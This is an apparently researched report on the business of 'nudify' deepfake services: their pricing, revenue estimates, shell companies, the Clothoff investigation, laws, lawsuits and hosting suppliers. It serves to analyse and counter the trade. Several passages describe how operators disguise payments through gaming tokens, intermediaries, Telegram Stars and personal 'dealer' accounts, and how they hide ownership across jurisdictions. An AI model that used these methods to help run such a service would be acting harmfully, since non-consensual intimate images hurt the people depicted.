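Nudify services sell credits, which they also give out as referral rewards. Customers buy a bundle in advance and spend part of it on each picture. Patane found services that call their credits coins, tokens, "gems" or "desires". Other services charge a monthly subscription, and some sell both.

### What customers pay for

Gibson and colleagues recorded the July 2024 prices of the 20 websites they studied. Fourteen had a free option. Eight of those generated nude images of a person from a photograph, but blurred them or covered them with a large watermark, so visitors had to pay for a usable image. The other six offered free clothing changes or images made without a photograph.

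In a later study by Kaylee Williams, a doctoral candidate at Columbia, 26 of 29 AI "undressing" apps also had a free trial or free tier (Bernard, 2025, *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI 'Undressing' Apps*). Only six sold single images or small bundles of credits, so the first purchase on most of them was a larger commitment.

Gibson and colleagues sorted the paid offers into three subscription models. One site, where a person did the editing, fell outside them.

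| Pricing model | Sites | What the customer gets for more money | Average price per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers with different features | 8 | More features, more images, faster and better results | $0.34 |
| Subscription with credits | 7 | More images, and a bigger discount on extra credits | $0.30 |
| One price for everything | 4 | No higher tier; about $16 a month | $0.35 |
| Human editor | 1 | More sexual content | $20 and up |

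On the 19 automated sites, the cheapest paid option averaged $0.31 an image and ranged from $0.06 to $1.00. A thousand images would cost $310 at the average price and $60 at the lowest. The paper gives the lower figure as $6, which is an arithmetic error.

Many higher-tier features are conveniences. Ten sites sold a better place in the queue, eight sold faster generation, and seven removed the watermark only for customers on the top tier. Sellers also charge more for explicit results. One site let anyone change a person's clothes for free but reserved undressing for its third tier. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue reports that prices on Telegram generally start at around $1 for an image or video, and that advanced features cost more.

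The institute gives 2026 website prices of $0.10 to $0.50 per image, $9.99 to $49.99 for a typical bundle of credits, and $9.99 to $19.99 for a monthly subscription. One bundle contains 500 credits for $9.99, or about two cents per credit. This is below the lowest per-image price, which suggests that an image on that site takes several credits.

It is unclear whether still images became cheaper between 2024 and 2026, because nobody has tracked the same services over time. The institute reports that the spread of these tools has pushed prices down, to as little as $1 a picture on some services, but the 2024 average of 31 cents was already within its range for 2026. Prices have fallen a long way since buyers on MrDeepFakes paid an average of $87.50 for a commissioned video.

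When customers buy credits in advance, the operator has the money before doing any work and keeps it if they lose interest. Customers with a few credits left also have a reason to return. Credits make small sales practical too. If a card processor takes a fixed 30 cents from every payment, the operator keeps one cent from a 31-cent picture but $9.70 from a $10 bundle of credits. The operator can also charge one credit for a picture and 20 for a video without asking for another payment, and customers may spend credits called "gems" more freely than dollars.

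A bank also learns less from a payment for tokens than from a payment for a fake nude. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) describes how Clothoff, one of the best-known nudify services, collected payments through seller accounts on G2A, a marketplace for video games. The listings presented Clothoff's tokens as downloadable gaming content. G2A suspended the sellers after Bellingcat's investigation.

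### How the money reaches the operator

The simplest way for an operator to accept cards is to open an account with an ordinary payment processor and hope that it doesn't examine the business closely. Bellingcat's *AnyDream* (2023) reported that one image service had taken money through Stripe, a large American processor, in breach of its rules. The processor can close such an account at any time, so many operators use a payment intermediary, a firm or person that takes the customer's money and passes it on.

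Some intermediaries charge the customer's card through a familiar checkout page and pay the operator in cryptocurrency. A bank that examines the transaction may see only a payment to the intermediary, and the nudify service has no account that the card network could close. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined 28 of the 181 sites in its study by hand, following the payment pages through to the processor, and found card options that worked this way. It did not publish how many of the 28 used them.

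Lakatos, working with Mantzarlis at Indicator, found the same approach in a July 2025 review of 85 sites. Some accepted cards through Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo or Telegram, either directly or via an intermediary called Luxury Fintech. The large payment companies may not know what they are handling, and the institute found no evidence that those on its list knew.

Customers can also send cryptocurrency themselves. Of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues studied, 17 accepted it, including five that accepted nothing else. This protects the operator because no bank can reverse the payment, but the customer needs a digital wallet and cryptocurrency. Four sites offered a discount of 10% to 20% for paying this way.

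Telegram has its own currency, Stars, which people buy through Apple's or Google's app store and spend inside the app. Apple or Google handles the card payment and sees only a purchase of Stars, while the nudify bot never receives the customer's card details. Most nudify bots on Telegram take Stars, and at least four of the 28 websites that the institute examined closely also took them.

*Binge, Bot, Repeat* (2026), a study of video piracy on Telegram, explains why bots suit illicit sellers. Telegram's payment tools work with Google Pay, Apple Pay and cryptocurrency wallets, so a seller doesn't need to build a payment system. A bot can also show payment instructions only after somebody messages it, which hides the sale from software that only scans public pages. Only two piracy channels in the study did this, but nudify bots can use the same tools.

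One website with more than a million visitors a month also pays individuals to take transfers. These "dealers" receive customers' money in personal accounts on services such as Venmo, Cash App, Zelle and Revolut, then pass it on, presumably after taking a share. The operators recruit them with a public Google form that promises $1,000 to $5,000 a month. Each payment looks to a bank like one person sending money to another. The dealers take on much of the risk because the accounts are in their names.

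Individual makers and resellers tend to sell pictures or access to a service through membership sites such as Patreon. Wang and colleagues found that some people who modify models put PayPal or Alipay links in their model descriptions to collect donations, while others linked to sites that charge for purchases or memberships.

### What the payment counts mean

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue also scanned all 181 sites automatically for signs of payment methods. Its results look very different from those of Gibson and colleagues, who reviewed 20 sites by hand.

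| Payment method | Institute's automated scan of 181 sites, March 2026 | Gibson and colleagues' review of 20 sites, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | 24 | 17 |
| PayPal | 20 | 8 |
| Credit cards | Visa's name or logo on 19, Mastercard's on 14 | 7 |
| Square | 39 | Not reported |
| Stripe | 25 in the text, 27 in the table | Not reported |

The reported share of sites accepting cryptocurrency fell from 85% to 13% in under two years, but the measurement methods are a much more likely explanation than a real decline. Only 154 of the 181 sites responded properly to the scan. Several payment firms also create a new wallet address for each purchase, which a scan cannot detect. The institute considers its figure an undercount.

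The card figures, by contrast, may be too high. The scan looked for the names, logos and software of payment companies, but the institute didn't check whether the sites could charge a card. A seller can copy a Visa logo in seconds to reassure customers who are nervous about paying. Of the 27 detections for Stripe, 25 were mentions in a page's content and only two came from payment software in the page's code. The count for Square may include pages unrelated to the company, since an image tool could use the word "square" for the shape of a picture.

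In 2025, 47 state attorneys general wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google Pay and Apple Pay about sellers of these tools. In the passage that Ding and colleagues quote, the officials note that sellers display the companies' logos, and they ask the companies to find and remove these sellers. A logo is good reason to investigate a site, but if the seller copied it or takes cards through an intermediary, the card company will have no merchant account in the seller's name to close.

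### Indicator's revenue estimate

The most widely quoted figure for the trade's income, $36 million a year, comes from Lakatos and Mantzarlis's review of 85 websites. They believed it was the first estimate of the services' overall turnover. AFP's *AI-powered 'nudify' apps fuel deadly wave of digital blackmail* (2025) reports that the sites might be worth "up to" that amount together, and that 18 of them had made between $2.6 million and $18.4 million in the six months to May.

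Doubling the six-month range gives $5.2 million to $36.8 million a year. The upper figure is so close to the headline figure of $36 million that the latter is probably the high estimate for 18 sites, even though AFP applies it to all 85. If so, it is at the high end for those 18 and excludes any revenue from the other 67.

The 85 sites had about 18.5 million visitors a month. Thred's *AI nudify websites are reportedly making millions* gives that figure as the total for six months. This is hard to believe because the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* reports almost 21 million visits to 31 such sites in May 2025 alone.

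If all 85 sites together earned $36 million a year, they made $3 million a month, or about 16 cents per visitor. They could earn that if only 1.6% of visitors paid $10 each month, or if 0.8% paid $20. Both are typical prices for a bundle or a month's subscription.

The total is sensitive to these assumptions. The next table shows yearly income for different shares of paying visitors and different monthly payments, assuming an audience of 18.5 million a month.

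| Share of visitors who pay in a month | $10 each | $20 each | $40 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | $6 million | $11 million | $22 million |
| 0.5% | $11 million | $22 million | $44 million |
| 1% | $22 million | $44 million | $89 million |
| 2% | $44 million | $89 million | $178 million |

None of these combinations is absurd, and the highest total is 32 times the lowest. If the low end of Indicator's range, $5.2 million a year, also covers all 85 sites, it is about 2 cents per visitor.

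The total also depends on which sites earned the money. If the 18 sites alone earned $36.8 million and attracted 60% of the visitors, they made about 28 cents per visitor. If the other 67 sites earned the same amount per visitor, they would have added nearly $25 million, bringing the total to about $61 million.

The estimate leaves out sales through Telegram bots, app stores and websites other than the 85. In 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue measured an audience of 40.1 million visitors a month, which would bring in about $78 million a year at 16 cents each. But its list includes face-swap tools and photo editors, whose visitors may be less likely to buy a fake nude, so this figure is only a rough guide to scale.

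Figures for one service, Clothoff, allow a partial check of the worked example. An anonymous whistleblower told *Der Spiegel* that Clothoff had an annual budget of about $3.5 million, as Ars Technica reported in *Nudify app's plan to dominate deepfake porn hinges on Reddit, docs show*. Indicator puts traffic to Clothoff's main website at 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than twice the monthly average for December 2024 to May 2025, which was therefore below a million. At that earlier rate, Clothoff would have needed more than 29 cents a visit to cover a $3.5 million budget from the main website alone, almost twice the 16 cents per visitor in the worked example. The gap per visitor would be wider because some people visit more than once.

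If the whistleblower's figure for Clothoff's budget is roughly right and sales paid for it, the low end of Indicator's range looks too low. A single service would have needed two-thirds of the income estimated for 18 sites. Clothoff may sell better than its competitors, and it also uses Telegram bots, whose customers don't appear in the website's traffic. But the figure could be wrong, and a budget is planned spending, which investors or savings might partly cover.

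### Costs and margins

No nudify operator has published accounts, and none of the studies estimates what it costs to make the images. If an operator rents a graphics card for $1 an hour and an image takes ten seconds, the computing costs about 0.3 cents per image, or roughly 1% of the average price in 2024.

Free images cost the operator more in total than paid ones. If 1% of visitors buy something and every visitor makes three free images, the operator produces 300 free images for each paying customer, which cost 83 cents. The 32 or so images in a $10 purchase cost 9 cents. If customers arrive unevenly and the graphics cards sit idle three-quarters of the time, the combined cost rises from 92 cents to $3.69.

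The same calculation helps explain why services charge extra for video. Users on 4chan have cut the time to generate a short clip on consumer hardware to about five minutes. At $1 an hour, such a clip costs around 8 cents, which a service can easily recover from a customer who pays a dollar. But if only one in 100 visitors buys, giving each visitor a free clip would cost over $8, most of what that buyer spends.

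Payment costs are also unknown, but four of the 20 sites offered discounts of 10% to 20% for paying in cryptocurrency. Those sellers probably expect other payment methods to cost them about that much, counting fees, refunds and the risk of a frozen account, though the discounts could also be ordinary sales promotion.

Affiliate commissions are the other large cost that outsiders can estimate. In 2024, the six services that disclosed their rates offered affiliates 25% to 50% of what a referred customer spent. The total cost to an operator depends on how many sales come through affiliates. Links on other websites brought the ten largest sites about 16% of their visits, but affiliates also work through search results and social media, so their share of sales could be much higher.

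The next table illustrates how these pieces combine in a $10 sale. The computing figures in particular depend on the assumptions above.

| | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, including free images | $0.92 (cards always busy) | $3.69 (cards busy a quarter of the time) |
| Affiliates, at 40% commission | $0.64 (16% of sales) | $2.00 (half of sales) |
| Payment costs | $1.00 (10%) | $2.00 (20%) |
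| Left for everything else | $7.44 | $2.31 |

"Everything else" includes staff, advertising, replacement web addresses and the operator's profit. A well-run service could plausibly keep much of its revenue after direct costs, which helps explain why so many people have entered the trade. But a leading service can spend millions of dollars a year, judging by Clothoff's reported budget. Ars Technica notes that when a fake nude sells for just a few dollars, profit seems to depend on attracting as many repeat customers as possible, which takes marketing.

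Fines have been a modest expense so far. Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* (2025) records a £50,000 penalty for the operator of a nudify site without effective age checks, and another £5,000 for ignoring a request for information. The company paid. Its income is not public, but £55,000 (around $70,000) is 3% to 24% of what an average site among Indicator's 18 would earn in a year. The company also blocked British visitors. Britain accounted for 3.1 million of the 161 million visits, or about 2%, to the ten largest sites on the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's list over three months, so blocking British visitors would cost those sites little.

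### Whether low prices favour large operators

Commissions and percentage fees shrink when a seller cuts its price, but the computing bill stays the same. If the $10 bundle in the example sold for $5, the operator would still have $3.26 left from each sale in the favourable case but would lose 69 cents in the unfavourable one, before paying any staff. Lower prices should hurt small operators first, because a big service has enough customers to keep its graphics cards busy and can spread the cost of developers and payment arrangements over more sales.

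The market already looks fairly concentrated. The most visited site on the institute's list had more than 9 million visitors a month, over a fifth of the total for all sites with traffic data. Established services also benefit from returning customers, because they don't have to pay to find them again.

Small sellers can avoid the problem by renting the technology from a larger service, which requires no graphics cards or knowledge of the models. In 2024, Gibson and colleagues found five sites advertising API access, which a seller can use to put its own brand on another service's tool. Access cost between $20 and $299 a month, and $92 on average. The most expensive plan included the right to resell, a manager and a marketing plan. If the fee covers the images, a reseller charging 31 cents each would recover the average cost with about 300 sales a month.

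Falling prices could therefore concentrate image generation in a few large services without reducing the number of websites that sell the images. Computing is also getting cheaper, and small operators can rent graphics cards as demand requires, which would weaken the advantage of size. Large services would still have better-known names and more reliable ways to get paid, both of which are harder for a newcomer to acquire than graphics cards.

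## Operators, shell companies and the choice of jurisdiction

Anyone who wants to sue, fine or arrest the operator of a nudify service must first find out who that is. Many sites name no company, and those that do may name one that exists only to receive payments. The same people may also own several sites that appear to compete.

### A different country for each part of the business

Registering a company abroad is common and usually lawful. A software firm might choose Delaware because investors know its company law, or Estonia because its e-Residency scheme lets foreigners set up and run a company online. Jurisdiction shopping means choosing where to register, bank or accept legal claims in order to weaken enforcement. Outsiders have to infer that purpose from the arrangement. A foreign company with a traceable owner and a working address gives little cause for suspicion, but a false address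 or a change of name while journalists are asking questions is harder to explain innocently.

An operator can register a company in one country, take payments in another and keep its servers in a third. The country of registration affects what a public register reveals about the owners and where a claimant can most easily sue the company. The place where customers' money arrives determines which banks and courts can freeze it. The terms of service usually name a country whose law governs them, but this mainly affects disputes with customers. The terms don't bind a prosecutor, or a woman whose photograph a customer uploaded, since she never agreed to them. To seize servers, police need the cooperation of the country where the servers are located, and they can arrest staff only where the staff live or travel.

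One of the busiest sites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined was registered in England and Belize, and its terms were under Estonian law. One of the English registrations was at a home address in Norwich. One company collected the customers' money and another provided the service. The institute thinks the English registration makes the business look legitimate to payment firms, the Belize registration hides the owners, and Estonia offers a favourable regime for digital services.

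The explanation is convincing for England and Belize but weaker for Estonia. E-Residency helps people who set up an Estonian company, but an operator doesn't get it by naming Estonian law in the terms. The clause might still discourage customers from making a claim, or the operator may have copied it from another site.

Operators benefit from having one company provide the service and another collect the payments. If a payment firm closes the collecting company's account, the service company still has the website and the customers and can find a new collector. Somebody who wins a judgment against the service company may find that it holds no money. Lawful businesses also split up this way, so the arrangement is suspicious mainly because it comes with hidden ownership.

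The institute could identify only 14 companies in its sample, with registrations in places including Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles. None had a single registration in a country with transparent ownership and governance. The institute concludes that these businesses consistently evade regulation.

That conclusion rests on a small, unusual group of 28 sites, which the institute chose for their relatively high traffic. It took the company names from the sites' terms and page footers, where operators supply the names themselves and can give false ones. It did not compare the companies with ordinary online businesses of similar size, some of which also register in odd places.

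### How many operators there are

The institute also looked for signs that some of the 181 sites on its list belonged to the same business. Registration records hid the owner's identity for 144 of them, or 80%, but this alone is weak evidence of a link because many registrars hide customers' details by default. The analysts therefore compared technical traces that operators tend to leave behind.

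The institute linked sites partly by their favicons, the small icons in browser tabs. Identical icon files produce the same hash, a short code computed from the file. The institute identified at least 12 operator clusters by matching icons alone, each with several web addresses. It found five more clusters that shared an IP address, which identifies a computer or service on the internet. Another five matches came from contact email addresses, and three from terms of service that named the same company. Nine more web addresses shared both an icon and an IP address, and ten shared one address at Vercel, a company that hosts websites.

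These clues differ in strength. Two sites with the same support email almost certainly have some business connection. A shared address at Vercel is much weaker evidence because unrelated customers of a large hosting company can have the same one. Matching icons may come from the same website template, or from a reseller that kept the icon of the service it rents, in which case the sites would share a supplier but not an owner. The method can also miss connections, because a careful operator could avoid all of these matches.

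The institute does not estimate the number of operators, but its figures suggest roughly 139 for the 181 sites. This assumes that every match is genuine, none overlap, all the addresses are on the list, and each of the 25 smaller groups contains only two sites. The number would be lower if those groups were larger, and it might also fall if analysts examined by hand the 153 sites they have not yet checked that way. The evidence supports the institute's claim that there are fewer operators than sites, but it doesn't show that a handful of people control the trade.

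Operators run several sites for at least two reasons. One is to reach different audiences. In one cluster, the operator had a main site, a second site with a similar name and three accounts on X, each aimed at an audience of a particular gender or sexual orientation. Another reason is that customers can use a different site if a registrar suspends the first.

### Clothoff

Clothoff is the best-documented case. A 2024 Bellingcat investigation exposed its disguised sales on the gaming marketplace G2A. Bellingcat also linked Clothoff to three other services, Nudify, Undress and DrawNudes. Together the four had received tens of millions of visits in four months.

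The investigators began with web addresses. Each service had many, often the same name with different endings. Some Undress addresses sent visitors to Clothoff, and one site with a Nudify address displayed an Undress banner. The team then used historical hosting records to find a dedicated server with 35 addresses containing "Clothoff", "Undress" and similar names. A dedicated server normally has one customer, so this is much better evidence of common control than a shared address at a large hosting company.

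Company names also linked the services. Google's older saved copies of at least three Clothoff sites named Itai Tech Ltd, which at first seemed connected only to Undress and Nudify. Clothoff had seemed connected to a different company, BS Europe OÜ, and DrawNudes to a third, GG Technology Ltd. The four services' payment pages also shared a template, and three named Golden Falcon FZCO, a company in the United Arab Emirates.

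The payment fronts provided the main links to named people. One G2A account that sold Clothoff's tokens listed a Delaware company, Aurora Borealis, whose chief executive was Vitalii Ionov, a Russian entrepreneur in Valencia. A second account sold some of the same products under identical titles and listed a New Zealand company in which Ionov held 96 of the 100 shares. Ionov also described himself as a board member of GGSel, a Russian games site that had once named GG Technology as its owner.

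These records connect Ionov to companies whose accounts apparently collected money for Clothoff. They do not prove that he owned or ran the service, which could have hired outsiders to take payments. Bellingcat called him a figurehead who "may be behind" the network, and its diagram distinguished verified connections from suspected ones. Neither Ionov nor his companies replied to Bellingcat's questions.

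How much a company record revealed depended heavily on the country. Britain's public register listed a woman from Latvia as the sole owner of Itai Tech and gave a virtual office in London as its address. The investigators found her social media accounts, but she did not reply. Golden Falcon was registered in a free-trade zone, where the investigators could not look up who had registered it. Even a public register can mislead, since the registered owner may only have lent their name.

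Serhii Cheromush, the registered owner of BS Europe, denies any involvement. He did not answer Bellingcat before publication, but in February 2025 he wrote that Clothoff had used his company's name without permission. He said the company had never owned the sites or taken money from their users, and that he had helped *The Guardian* identify the people responsible.

His account is plausible because Clothoff has given false information about itself elsewhere. A blog about AI published an interview with a Clothoff chief executive whose portrait appeared to be AI-generated. The service later listed a company called Grupo Digital at an address in Buenos Aires. Journalists who went there found the office of a political YouTube channel, where an employee had never heard of Clothoff, according to CBS News' *AI "nudify" sites lack transparency, researcher says*.

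While Bellingcat was investigating DrawNudes, its stated owner changed from another company to Sol Ecom, a Florida company. Sol Ecom's registered owner also had businesses, at least on paper, selling concrete, prayer beads and pet toys. The timing makes the change look like an attempt to evade scrutiny, although Bellingcat could not show who ordered it or why.

Later reporting focused on Clothoff's finances and managers. The budget a whistleblower described to *Der Spiegel* suggests a substantial company. This fits the view of Bellingcat researcher Kolina Koltai, who told CBS she thought the people behind the large sites had built complex networks before. *The Guardian* linked Clothoff to Alaiksandr Babichau and Dasha Babicheva, a brother and sister in Minsk, Belarus.

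Both siblings are defendants in a lawsuit filed in October 2025 in a federal court in New Jersey. The plaintiff, then 17, says a classmate used Clothoff on an Instagram photograph taken when she was 14. According to Indicator, she alleges in her complaint that AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd., registered in the British Virgin Islands, is the company behind the service, and that the siblings developed and oversee it. No court is known to have tested these allegations.

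In a statement to Fox News, Clothoff said it was "technically impossible" to use its service to make sexual images of children and that the company blocks attempts involving people who have not consented. It did not explain how its software could detect from a photograph whether the person had consented.

The suit asks the court to make the owners delete all the images and close the service. According to India Weekly, it also names Telegram as a nominal defendant because Telegram hosted bots that gave access to Clothoff. Plaintiffs include a nominal defendant mainly so that a court's order can bind it, which could matter if the siblings never appear. TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight deepfake* describes even finding the defendants as a challenge.

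The table brings together the places connected with Clothoff.

| Part of the business | Place | Evidence | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | British Virgin Islands | New Jersey complaint | Allegation |
| Company | Estonia | BS Europe's name on Clothoff's main site | The owner says Clothoff used the name without permission |
| Company | Britain | Itai Tech's name on older copies of Clothoff sites | Its exact role is unclear |
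| Company | Argentina | Address on the site | The office had no connection with Clothoff |
| Money | Delaware and New Zealand | Companies behind two G2A accounts | They may have been hired collectors |
| Money | United Arab Emirates | Company named on payment pages in the network | Hidden ownership |
| Managers | Belarus | *The Guardian* and the New Jersey complaint | Allegation |

An investigator who starts from the company named on the website could easily spend months looking in the wrong country. The complaint also alleges that several other nudify services use Clothoff's API. If that is true, a Clothoff shutdown would also disable some sites that appear independent, including sites whose owners have no other connection with it.

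### Which laws cover the operator

Early laws on synthetic NCII mainly targeted people who share pictures. Newer laws increasingly cover people who make the pictures or supply the tool, so these laws matter more to an operator.

| Law | Conduct it covers | Effect on a nudify operator |
|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, May 2025 | Publishing intimate images without consent; platforms must remove reported images within 48 hours | Little direct effect if the service only delivers pictures privately to customers |
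| UK Data (Use and Access) Act offences, in force since February 2026 | Creating or requesting an intimate image of an adult without consent | Bears most clearly on the customer |
| UK Crime and Policing Act, April 2026 | Providing a nudification tool; a 48-hour deadline also applies to removing reported images | Directly criminal |
| EU ban, part of the AI Omnibus | Nudification tools | A ban on the product itself, with conflicting accounts of when it starts to apply |
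| Minnesota law | Nudification technology | A ban on the product itself, which xAI is challenging in court |

The main gap in American federal law is the private sale. Prosecutors could perhaps argue that an operator helped a customer publish a picture, but they would probably need evidence that the operator knew the customer planned to publish it.

Shane Vogt, one of the lawyers in the New Jersey case, told Indicator that existing law supports claims against Clothoff, including product liability, which covers harm from defective or dangerous products. Vogt first sued the classmate and others who had used the tools, but such defendants can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. Suing the service avoids this obstacle, although the defendants may be harder to find.

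The British offence of providing a tool is simpler to apply because the prosecution doesn't need to trace a particular picture. But it still needs a defendant, and a British company or a director living in Britain is much easier to reach than a manager in Minsk. Britain's earlier rules on age checks show how little operators may care about a law they don't expect anyone to enforce. Since July 2025, pornographic sites available in Britain have had to check visitors' ages. Of the 163 nudify sites the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could open from Britain in April 2026, two had real checks, 61 asked visitors to click a button, and 100 did nothing.

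Britain's Online Safety Act requires social media and search companies to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, but its main duties don't cover app stores. The institute wants the government to include them. It also thinks Ofcom's powers to disrupt a service's business might apply to firms that help nudify services collect money, but is unsure whether they cover cryptocurrency companies.

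AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat* recounts how the backlash against Grok in Europe led to a ban on nudification tools in the AI Omnibus, a law meant to simplify digital regulation. The EU's AI Act, which the Omnibus amends, already covers foreign companies that offer AI systems in the EU, so an operator could not escape it merely by registering in Belize. But collecting a fine from a company with no European assets would be difficult.

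Minnesota's law banning nudification tools takes its definition of "intimate parts" from the state's criminal code on sexual conduct. That definition includes the inner thigh, and the law doesn't require the image to be non-consensual. Masnick and Moody, in *nudification*, a page of posts on the technology news site Techdirt, argue that the law therefore covers pictures that may be harmless. Techdirt had already supported xAI's challenge on free speech grounds in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026), despite its low opinion of Elon Musk.

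In September 2026 a judge ruled against xAI, apparently because the company had waited almost three months to sue and so had trouble showing that it faced irreparable harm. That reasoning leaves open whether the law is constitutional.

If a ban applies only where consent is missing, an operator can point to terms that tell customers to obtain permission. A ban without that condition is easier to enforce, but it also forbids a tool that adults might use on their own pictures. Legislators could reduce this problem by considering how the seller advertises the tool.

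### Cases against operators

San Francisco brought the first prominent case in 2024, when it sued the operators of 16 nudify websites. Its second amended complaint lists five companies, five individuals and other defendants the city had not yet identified. Two of the companies, Itai Tech and Sol Ecom, also appear in Bellingcat's investigation. The overlap suggests that journalists' work on company records can help prosecutors, although the city also investigated on its own.

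One company, Briver LLC, settled in May 2025, agreeing to pay $100,000 and to accept a permanent ban on operating such websites. The San Francisco City Attorney (2025) announced that ten of the most-visited sites were by then offline or no longer accessible in California. Some domain registrars and registries had helped. A registrar sells web addresses to the public, and a registry runs all the addresses with a particular ending, such as ".com".

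City Attorney David Chiu later told Indicator that the city had served eight defendants with the lawsuit and was still trying to serve one more person. Two defendants, Briver and an individual named Richard Tang, had settled. The city expected default judgments, which a court can grant when a defendant fails to respond, against at least three others: Itai Tech, Defirex and CodeBionic Labs.

The three companies facing default are all registered in Europe, one in Britain and two in Estonia. They may have thought it safer to ignore the Californian court than to appear before it, because its judgment has no automatic force in Britain or Estonia. Three companies are too few to establish a pattern.

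Itai Tech paid the £55,000 in penalties that Ofcom imposed in 2025, although it was apparently ignoring an American lawsuit. It may have responded to Ofcom because a British regulator can more easily pursue a British company. The penalties were also a known and modest sum, whereas the lawsuit could have forced the company to disclose its records and owners. Either way, the company's registration in Britain gave Ofcom practical leverage over it.

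In June 2025, Meta sued Joy Timeline HK Limited in Hong Kong, where the company was based, to stop it from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Meta identified the company as the business behind the CrushAI apps. A judgment from a local court should be easier to enforce than a foreign one, but this one would keep the company's ads off Meta's platforms, and the apps could stay open. It is unclear whether the court has ruled.

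Some victims sue before they know which company made the tool. In June 2026, more than a dozen parents and their daughters sued a Pennsylvania private school and several unnamed AI companies in federal court, according to Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students*. The school is easy to find and serve, so it could bear most of the liability even if the operators earned the money.

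Other plaintiffs sue the developers of the models. Huo (2026), in *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*, reports that new plaintiffs have joined a case against Stability AI and SpaceXAI, the current name of xAI. They say people used the companies' tools to make sexual images of them as children. Both companies are easy to find and have assets, but it is harder to argue that a developer is responsible, particularly for a model that other people downloaded and altered. If such cases succeed, they would put pressure on developers regardless of which country an operator chooses.

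### Whether shared suppliers are a chokepoint

A lawsuit can have an effect even if the operator never appears in court. When San Francisco sued, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford told O'Brien and Hadero (2024) that the city might win by default and get orders affecting registrars, web hosts and payment processors. Such orders could close the sites without anyone finding their owners. How well this works depends on how many suppliers the sites share and how quickly an operator can replace one.

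The Institute for Strategic Dialogue collected public technical records for its 181 sites and found that many used the same few companies.

| Supplier | What it provides | Sites or share of sites |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Faster delivery of pages and protection from attacks | 104 (about 58%) |
| Vercel | Hosting for the part of a site that visitors see | 28 (16%) |
| Namecheap | Registration of web addresses | 65 (about 36%) |
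| GoDaddy | Registration of web addresses | About 12% |
| Cloudflare's registrar | Registration of web addresses | About 12% |
| Google Trust Services | Certificates for encrypted connections | 58% |
| Let's Encrypt | Certificates for encrypted connections | 31% |

Other samples give similar results for Cloudflare. In a smaller 2025 Indicator sample of ten leading sites, Cloudflare served five, and six let customers sign in with a Google account.

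Many lawful websites use the same suppliers, which makes the figures less striking, and the institute found no indication that any of the companies knew it played a role in the trade. The certificate figures may also count dependence on Cloudflare twice, because Cloudflare obtains its customers' certificates from outside issuers, including Google. If Cloudflare dropped a site, the operator would probably have to replace the certificate anyway.

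A chokepoint is a supplier that many sellers depend on and cannot easily replace. Many sellers depend on Cloudflare and certificate issuers, but can replace either fairly easily. A site that loses Cloudflare still has its own server, models and customer accounts. It may be slower and more exposed to attack until the operator finds another provider, and its server may become easier to trace, because Cloudflare normally stands between visitors and the server. Certificates are even easier to replace, since several issuers provide them free and automatically.

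Losing a web address does more damage, because it interrupts the direct visits and unpaid searches that bring the largest services most of their traffic. The operator can buy another address within minutes, but customers have to find it. A registry can do more than a registrar, because an operator cannot escape the registry's suspension by moving the address to another registrar. The services in the Clothoff network had prepared for this by holding the same name under many endings, some run by different registries.

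Operators may find Google's sign-in tool hard to replace. They can quickly add another way to log in, but customers who signed up through Google may lose access to their old accounts and the credits in them. The operator would then have to move those accounts or face complaints from people who had paid in advance.

The institute thinks a few decisions by Cloudflare, Namecheap or Google could disrupt a disproportionate share of the sites, but that lasting pressure would require several suppliers to act together. Its analysts compiled their list of sites largely through ordinary searches, so finding the sites is not the main obstacle. The suppliers would have to keep checking for replacements and share what they found, because an operator who loses one supplier at a time can recover before the next one acts.

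## What bans, takedowns and payment cut-offs have achieved

Companies, courts and police have tried most of the obvious measures against synthetic NCII, including seizing web addresses, withdrawing card payments, banning files and removing apps. Few of these measures can be judged well from the available data, and the best data come from forums where people share fake nudes, not from the services that make them.

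### Suppression, displacement and deterrence

Enforcement suppresses a trade when less of it happens than would have happened without enforcement. It displaces a trade when the activity continues elsewhere, such as on another website, in a private chat group or on a customer's own computer. Deterrence is one way to suppress a trade, in which people who could still buy, sell or share choose not to because they fear the consequences.

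Suppose a nudify service with 1,000 paying customers closes. If 600 of them move to competitors, 100 learn to make the images at home and 300 give up, enforcement has displaced 70% of the customers and stopped 30%. Someone tracking only the closed site would see a 100% fall, while someone tracking only the competitors would see 600 new customers and no benefit. If the competitors also attract 500 first-time customers, the whole trade will have grown even though 300 people stopped.

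To separate these effects, researchers need counts for the closed site and its likely replacements before and after the closure, and an estimate of what would have happened without it. Deterrence is harder to detect because researchers need to observe people who face a new legal risk but can still reach the service. Britain is a possible test case because customers there have been committing an offence since 6 February 2026, while most of the sites stayed open to them. If British visits fell after that date and visits from comparable countries didn't, deterrence would be the likely reason. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's published figure of 3.1 million British visits can't be used for this comparison because it combines December, January and February.

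### The closure of MrDeepFakes

On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump had already indicated he would sign. A week later MrDeepFakes, the largest site devoted to sexual deepfakes, shut down and blamed a "critical service provider" that had permanently withdrawn its service. Nobody has confirmed that the Act caused this. *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026) instead links the closure to an investigation of the site by three news organisations.

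Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, treated the vote and the closure as one event and looked for its effect on three other forums. One was 4chan's board for adult requests. They did not name the other two. Website A is a large forum for sexual media with a section for deepfakes. Website B is a pornographic image board where users label their posts "AI-generated", "Fakes" or "Celebrities", among dozens of other categories. The data cover 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025, including 23 after the vote.

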